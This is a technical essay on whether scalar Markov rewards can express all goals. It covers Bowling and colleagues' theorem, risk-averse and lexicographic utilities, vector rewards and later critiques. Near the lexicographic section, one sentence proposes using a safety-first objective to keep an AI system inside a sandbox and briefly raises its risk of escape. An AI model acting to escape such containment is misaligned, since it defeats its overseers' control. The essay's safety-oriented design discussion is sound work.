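To show how a dislike of risk can cause trouble, Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that ranks policies by their average total reward minus a penalty weight times the variance, a measure of how widely the total varies. The agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. If the two random rewards are equally likely, always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, with no variance, and ranks higher once the penalty weight exceeds 2.

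An agent that can't take the first reward into account can't follow the offsetting policy. Bowling and colleagues conclude that the goal breaks the fifth axiom and that recording the first reward in the state solves the problem. That solution works if the aim is only to make the offsetting policy optimal. But they interpret the reward hypothesis as requiring a reward that ranks all policies correctly, and recording the first reward in the state doesn't produce such a ranking.

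To see why, take a penalty weight of 1, so that the score is the average minus the variance, and compare a sure 0 with an even chance of 0 or 3. The gamble has an average of 1.5 and a variance of 2.25, so it scores −0.75 and ranks below the sure 0, even though it never pays less than 0. Under independence, an equal mixture of the gamble and the sure 0 should then rank above the gamble alone. But the mixture pays 3 a quarter of the time, with an average of 0.75 and a variance of about 1.69, so it scores about −0.94 and ranks below the gamble. Independence fails, so no scalar reward reproduces the full ranking, whatever information the state includes.

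The same problem arises in Bowling and colleagues' example, although they don't mention it. With a penalty weight of 3, the offsetting policy scores 1 and the policy of always choosing 1 scores 0.75. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between these two policies scores 0.69, less than either.

Variance causes this trouble because it depends on all the possible outcomes together, so one can't score a single history without knowing the others. An agent can avoid risk without breaking independence if it scores each history separately, using a utility that rises more slowly as the total grows. One such goal satisfies all five axioms. Suppose each transition has a payoff x of at least 0, and a history with total payoff S has the exponential utility

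u = (1 − e^(−βS))/β,

where a larger positive β means a stronger dislike of risk. Putting a transition with payoff x in front of the history changes its utility to

(1 − e^(−β(x + S)))/β = (1 − e^(−βx))/β + e^(−βx)u.

This has the form that the Markov Reward Theorem requires, with r = (1 − e^(−βx))/β and γ = e^(−βx). For example, if β is about 0.69, a payoff of 1 gives a reward of about 0.72 and a discount of about 0.5. A sure payoff of 1 is then worth about 0.72, while an even chance of 0 or 2 is worth about 0.54, so the agent prefers the sure payoff. Bowling and colleagues don't give this example, but it shows that a Markov reward can express a dislike of risk. A negative payoff would make γ greater than 1, which their theorem doesn't allow.

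With exponential utility, past winnings never affect which gamble the agent prefers, but they do affect many people's preferences. If utility is instead the square root of the total payoff, someone with nothing is indifferent between a sure 1 and an even chance of 0 or 4, because both have an expected utility of 1. Someone who already has 5 prefers the gamble, which has an expected utility of about 2.62, compared with 2.45 for the sure 1. This goal satisfies the first four axioms but not the fifth. Adding a record of the winnings so far is enough to make it satisfy the fifth too.

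Skalse and Abate proved that if the discount is fixed at 0.5 or more, no Markov reward can turn a discounted total into any of the standard risk-averse utilities, including the exponential one. This doesn't contradict the exponential example, because they discount the original payoffs and require one fixed discount throughout, whereas in the example the payoffs are undiscounted and γ varies with each payoff.

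Skalse and Abate also note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where only one path leads to each state. The state therefore records the past, and a reward can express any utility. They don't consider this a satisfactory solution, because the designer would need to know the environment in detail and the reward might not work in other environments.

### Whether vector rewards express more

Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, made precise the claim that vector rewards can express more than scalar ones. Miura counts a policy as acceptable if the expected total of each reward component reaches a set minimum. For deterministic policies, which never choose at random, a Markov vector reward can separate any acceptable set from any unacceptable one. The only condition is that no acceptable policy matches an unacceptable one in the expected discounted frequency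 with which it takes each action in each state. The reward never needs more components than there are unacceptable policies.

Miura's example is the robot that must turn left in one room and right in the other. Suppose each right turn earns +1 in one component of the reward and −1 in the other, left turns earn nothing, and the discount is 0.9. The first component then totals 0 for always turning left, 10 for always turning right, and about 4.7 or 5.3 for the two acceptable policies. Requiring at least 2 from the first component and at least −8 from the second accepts only policies whose first total is between 2 and 8. The second component is the negative of the first and measures nothing new, so the extra expressive power comes from setting an upper limit as well as a lower one.

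These limits also allow an unwanted policy, in which a robot tosses a coin once and then either always turns left or always turns right. Its expected total is 5, so it meets the limits. No other Markov vector reward and set of minimums would fix this. On average, this robot makes each turn in each room exactly as often as a second robot that tosses a coin to choose between the two acceptable policies. The second robot meets any minimums that both acceptable policies meet, so the first robot does too. A scalar reward that depends on the previous turn can distinguish between the two robots.

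Miura observes that tasks of this kind can violate independence. Bowling and colleagues likewise reply that the added expressive power requires giving up at least one axiom. They describe the trade-off fairly, but this doesn't show that every reasonable goal must satisfy the axioms.

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying goals by which rankings of policies each can express. The 17 include reward machines, which give a scalar reward a limited record of the past, and rules in temporal logic such as "eventually reach the goal". Each of these two can express a task that the other can't. Subramani and colleagues argue that no method is both more expressive than the rest and easy to optimise with current techniques.

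### Goals about what an agent could do

The instruction "You should always be able to return to the start" requires that a return remain possible, whether or not the agent ever makes one. Skalse and Abate call tasks like this, which depend on what is possible, modal tasks. They could be useful when engineers train a robot in an imperfect simulation, because it may be safer to avoid states from which the robot could quickly get into danger than to avoid only the dangerous states.

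Skalse and Abate proved that in any one environment, some ordinary Markov reward ranks policies in the same order as a modal task does. No single reward does so in every environment, unless the task doesn't depend on what is possible. To write a reward for the instruction about returning, a designer would have to work out every state from which the agent can get back to the start. Skalse and Abate argue that this defeats much of the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let agents pursue a task in environments that nobody has mapped.

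The difficulty comes from Bowling and colleagues' definition of a goal as a preference over the agent's histories, rather than from their axioms. Imagine two buildings that differ only in whether a door locks silently behind the robot. If the robot never tries to go back, its history is the same in both, so a preference over histories can't rank one building above the other. But a designer who can see the lock can supply an ordinary scalar reward that depends on it.

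## How have later authors used the theorem?

Supporters of scalar reward can cite the theorem to show that every goal that meets its five axioms has a Markov reward, while sceptics can use it to look for reasonable goals that break an axiom. Several later authors have looked for such goals, including the theorem's co-author David Abel.

### Values that people can't compare

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, question three habits of the field: studying environments more than agents, treating learning as a search that ends with a solution, and assuming that all goals amount to maximising reward. They propose to drop the first two but ask only for "nuance" on the third. They don't think the reward hypothesis is really a "dogma", because Sutton offered it as a hypothesis and it led to many of the field's best-known results. They worry that anyone who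 writes down a Markov reward forces the goal to satisfy all five axioms, often without asking whether it should.

Their main example is completeness, the axiom that any two options can be compared. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who has written about values that seem to share no common scale, such as happiness and justice. The same may be true of a walk on the beach and eating breakfast. Chang observes that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, because "it must be greater in some respect, such as mass or length".

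Being unable to compare two things is different from liking them equally. Suppose you are torn between the walk and the breakfast. If they were equally good, slightly better coffee would make you prefer the breakfast. If you are still torn after the coffee improves, neither option is better and they aren't equally good. Completeness rules out this kind of preference, and giving each option a single number can't represent it, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

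A vector reward can represent a goal that leaves some policies unranked. Suppose an agent receives one number for happiness and one for justice, and a policy counts as better only if it has a higher expected total on one and at least as high a total on the other. A policy with totals of 3 for happiness and 1 for justice is then better than one with 2 and 1, but it has no ranking against one with 1 and 3. An agent facing those last two must still choose. If its scalar reward is the sum of the two numbers, it would never choose a policy that the goal ranks below another available one. But the sum makes the last two policies exactly equal, while the goal leaves them unranked. The scalar reward therefore fails Bowling and colleagues' demanding test, although it would satisfy a designer who only needs an acceptable choice.

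Chang's example also suggests a reply to the objection. Anyone can compare a stick and a ball once they are told to compare mass, and the goals that designers give machines often specify what matters. Incomparability is a more serious problem for broad goals, such as living well or governing fairly, where people haven't agreed on what to measure. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan note that the economist Robert Aumann had already criticised completeness in 1962 for demanding too much of the person with the preferences.

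They add that independence excludes risk-sensitive goals because of the Allais paradox, which the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. The standard version involves lotteries with 100 tickets:

| Lottery | 89 tickets | 10 tickets | 1 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
| C | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

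Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain, but prefer D to C. A and B pay the same on the first 89 tickets, as do C and D. On the other 11 tickets, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. Under independence, those first 89 tickets can't affect the choice within either pair, so anyone who prefers A to B must also prefer C to D.

In the paradox, independence excludes placing extra value on certainty. It doesn't exclude every dislike of risk, since exponential utility satisfies all five axioms. Somebody who places extra value on certainty might not want a machine to do the same.

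Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan recommend being open to other languages for goals, including limits, logical rules and open-ended goals, and they point out that a preference relation is only one of these languages. *The syntax and semantics of goals* adds that what a language can express is only one way to judge it. Much of the historical appeal of rewards comes from what agents can compute with them. A reward gives an agent feedback it can learn from at each step, whereas a ranking of distributions only shows which one is better. So a language that expresses more goals could still be less useful.

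### Giving up continuity

Shakerinava and colleagues drop the continuity axiom and work out what replaces the scalar reward. They start from a theorem that the mathematician Melvin Hausner published in 1954. If preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence but not continuity, each outcome still has a utility, but this utility is a list of numbers. An agent with such preferences chooses between two options by comparing the expected values of the first number. If these tie, it compares those of the second, and so on. Such goals are called "lexicographic" because dictionaries order words in the same way. If the list has only one number, Hausner's theorem reduces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

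Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how long the list has to be. Shakerinava and colleagues found a simple condition under which two numbers are enough. Under their Safety First axiom, one outcome is so bad that any chance of it is worse than any safe option. For example, a factory robot that follows this axiom would stand idle rather than accept a one-in-a-billion chance of killing somebody. This violates continuity, because no gamble between a very productive day and a death is exactly as good as an idle day.

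The axiom only compares risky options with perfectly safe ones, but independence extends it to pairs of risky options. Suppose one plan has a 99% chance of safety and a payoff of 1 if all goes well, and another has a 98% chance of safety and a payoff of 1,000. Both plans carry a 1% chance of disaster, which we can set aside by independence. In the remaining 99%, the first plan is perfectly safe and the second still has a 1-in-99 chance of disaster, so the first plan is better by Safety First.

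The two-part utility gives the same answer. A safe outcome with payoff x has utility (0, x) and a disaster (−1, 0). The first plan has expected utility (−0.01, 0.99) and the second (−0.02, 980). Since −0.01 is greater than −0.02, the first plan ranks higher regardless of the payoffs.

A scalar reward with a large penalty for disaster can imitate this in some cases. A penalty of 100,000 ranks the plans correctly, with the first worth about −999 and the second −1,020. But if the second plan's payoff rises to 10,000, its value becomes 7,800 and the ranking reverses. A larger penalty would fix this case but fail in another. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that when the environment is known and fixed, a designer may be able to find a simpler scalar reward that is good enough for the task. The penalty then only has to outweigh the largest gain the environment offers.

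To apply Hausner's theorem to agents that act in steps, Shakerinava and colleagues add memorylessness, under which the past never changes the ranking of two futures. In the safety case, if a step with reward r comes before a future that has probability s of being safe, the second part of the utility becomes

s × r + γ × (second part of the future's utility).

A reward of 10 today therefore counts as 9 if there is a 90% chance that no disaster follows. They also show that if one keeps Bowling and colleagues' fifth axiom, with a single fixed γ, and drops only continuity, the familiar formula u(t·h) = r(t) + γu(h) still holds, except that r and u are now vectors rather than single numbers.

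Lexicographic goals are also easier to pursue than constrained ones in some respects. With an ordinary scalar reward in a Markov environment, there is a policy that always takes the same action in the same state and is best from every starting point. Szepesvári's example showed that constrained goals lack this property, but Shakerinava and colleagues proved that lexicographic goals have it. They attribute the difference to independence, which only the lexicographic goals satisfy. However, their proof assumes that every objective has a discount factor below 1. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't cover their own main example, a safety goal whose discount factor is exactly 1 because a disaster next year is as bad as one today.

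They also write that lexicographic goals may be less common in practice, because they suit only objectives that nobody is willing to trade off. Since almost everything carries some risk, a delivery van that put safety strictly first would probably never leave the depot. Its deliveries would matter only when two options were exactly equally dangerous.

Treating small differences in safety as ties can break transitivity. Suppose differences of up to half a percentage point don't count, and three plans have safety of 99%, 98.6% and 98.2% and payoffs of 1, 2 and 3. The second plan beats the first on payoff and the third beats the second, but the first beats the third on safety. Shakerinava and colleagues suggest a more suitable use, keeping an AI system inside a sandbox (a closed computing environment). Some actions there may carry no risk of escape, which leaves the system room to pursue its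 second objective.

### Do living things break the axioms?

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Mani Hamidi and the anthropologist Terrence Deacon accept the theorem and use it to describe how organisms differ from reward maximisers. They distinguish an organism's ultimate goal, surviving long enough to reproduce, from the goals that serve it, such as finding food or keeping a steady body temperature. They argue that the ultimate goal violates the theorem's completeness axiom and that the other goals violate its independence axiom.

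Hamidi and Deacon base their argument about completeness on evolution. They argue that species often escape competition by moving into a new niche, which produces a growing collection of organisms that no common scale can rank. They quote the remark that "grass does not preclude grasshoppers", and neither of these is better at being alive. They also describe survival as a threshold that an organism either meets or doesn't, rather than a quantity to maximise, and conclude that such a goal allows no complete ranking.

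This doesn't follow for any individual agent. The theorem concerns the preference relation of one agent or designer. A grasshopper never has to choose between life as a grasshopper and life as grass, and a biologist's inability to rank the two isn't evidence that the grasshopper can't rank its own possible futures. At most, the example shows that evolution has no overall ranking. But Hamidi and Deacon say that evolution has no purpose and can't be an agent.

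A survival threshold can also produce a complete ranking. If every history in which the organism reproduces has a utility of 1 and every other history has 0, then expected utility is the probability of reproducing, and any two options can be compared. Many ways of living tie under this goal, which completeness allows.

The argument would be stronger if something like evolution took place inside a single brain. Hamidi and Deacon discuss Darwinian neurodynamics, a group of hypotheses in which patterns of neural activity copy themselves, vary and compete during an animal's lifetime. They suggest that some of these patterns could act as reward functions. A brain with several rival reward functions and no way to rank them might well have incomplete preferences. But they describe their treatment as largely conceptual and don't give evidence of an animal with incomplete preferences. An experiment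 might look for one by offering an animal two foods it wavers between, then slightly improving one to see whether it still wavers.

On independence, their example is an animal that gathers food within a limit on risk. The best policy may then be random, such as foraging half the time, whereas a scalar reward always has a best policy that isn't random. They are right that no scalar reward can express a limit on average risk. Their argument is weaker where it treats bodily limits as limits on averages. A mammal that overheats one afternoon dies, even if its average temperature across all the afternoons it might have had is normal. A scalar reward can express this kind of limit by giving a low utility to every history that crosses it. Irregular foraging wouldn't prove that an animal has a limit on average risk either, because the animal might vary its habits to make them harder for predators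 to learn.

### Citing only the negative half

*Agent-centric learning* (Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2025) cites Bowling and colleagues for the claim that a reward "may lack the expressive power to represent all desirable orderings over policies". This is accurate, but it omits the positive half of the theorem and doesn't mention that memory can make a goal expressible as a reward if the goal breaks only the fifth axiom. Readers could easily conclude that reward fails for complicated goals in general.

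Zhou and colleagues then connect this limit to what they call "steady-state type" failures, in which an agent keeps trying something impossible, such as walking through a wall. But the robot in the original steady-state case never enters the room where the two policies differ, and it does nothing wrong. An agent that keeps walking into a wall has a different problem, such as a badly chosen reward.

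Zhou and colleagues propose instead that an agent look after its own knowledge. In their example, an agent that plays melodies keeps a library of small programs, such as one for repeating a pattern, and tries to keep the library easy to rework in many different but predictable ways. They measure this flexibility with a formula and use the result as a reward for the part of the agent that maintains the library. This reward is also a single number, so the proposal changes the source of the reward, but the limits on what a scalar can express still apply.

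### Combining several signals in practice

Bowling doesn't seem to have published a later verdict on the dispute. A reference list from TalkRL, a reinforcement learning podcast, includes two later papers he wrote with Abel, Dabney, Precup, Singh and others: *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* and *Agency is Frame-Dependent*. As their titles suggest, both are about agents rather than rewards.

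Sutton has continued to defend reward in undated slides. He describes it as "goals in terms of experience", quotes "Reward is enough", and presents reward as one of four steps by which AI became "more grounded, learnable, and scalable". This defence would still support using reward if some goals could not be expressed as a scalar reward, because it also rests on how well agents can learn.

Silver and Sutton return to the subject in their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience", where they argue that AI systems should learn mainly from their own interaction with the world. They want rewards to come from measured consequences, such as a person's heart rate or exam results, rather than from an expert's opinion of what the system did. TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) quotes their argument that, for the same reason as in "Reward is enough",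 even a single signal of this kind "may be sufficient to induce broadly capable intelligence".

The essay also allows for many signals. As the blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* explains, Silver and Sutton propose a high-level objective that represents what people want and a lower-level reward function that selects and combines measurements to serve it. For example, a health assistant might combine data on sleep, exercise and diet, and change the combination when its user complains of tiredness. The agent still receives one number at a time. If the combination changes in response to feedback, the reward depends on the past, which the first four axioms allow. The arrangement resembles the cycle of review that Vamplew and colleagues proposed, except that they want the agent to learn about each objective separately.

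*Experience Is More Than Reward* criticizes Silver and Sutton for not explaining how the process would work, and asks which signal should dominate when two conflict. For example, an early run might improve the user's fitness but cut into their sleep. The theorem can't answer this because someone has to supply the ranking first.

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they grade answers by a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. They usually combine the results into a weighted average. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) compared training on this average with alternating between groups of criteria, such as accuracy or completeness, one at a time. They trained four sizes of the Qwen3 language model on 4,000 examples from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with expert-written rubrics, and tested them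 on another 1,000. Alternating gave higher scores at every size, with averages over five runs of 0.576 against 0.556 for the smallest model and 0.788 against 0.762 for the largest.

Lan and colleagues explain the gains by arguing that averaging hides differences between answers. When one model wrote 16 answers to each question, the variance of the averaged score was 0.10, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for the separate groups of criteria. This can't be the whole explanation, because their training method divides the scores for each set of answers by their standard deviation, which cancels any uniform shrinking. The order of the groups also mattered. For the second-smallest model, searching for a good order raised the score from 0.712 to as much as 0.746. But the model learned from a single number at each stage, so the gains came from changing that number during training rather than from a vector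 reward.
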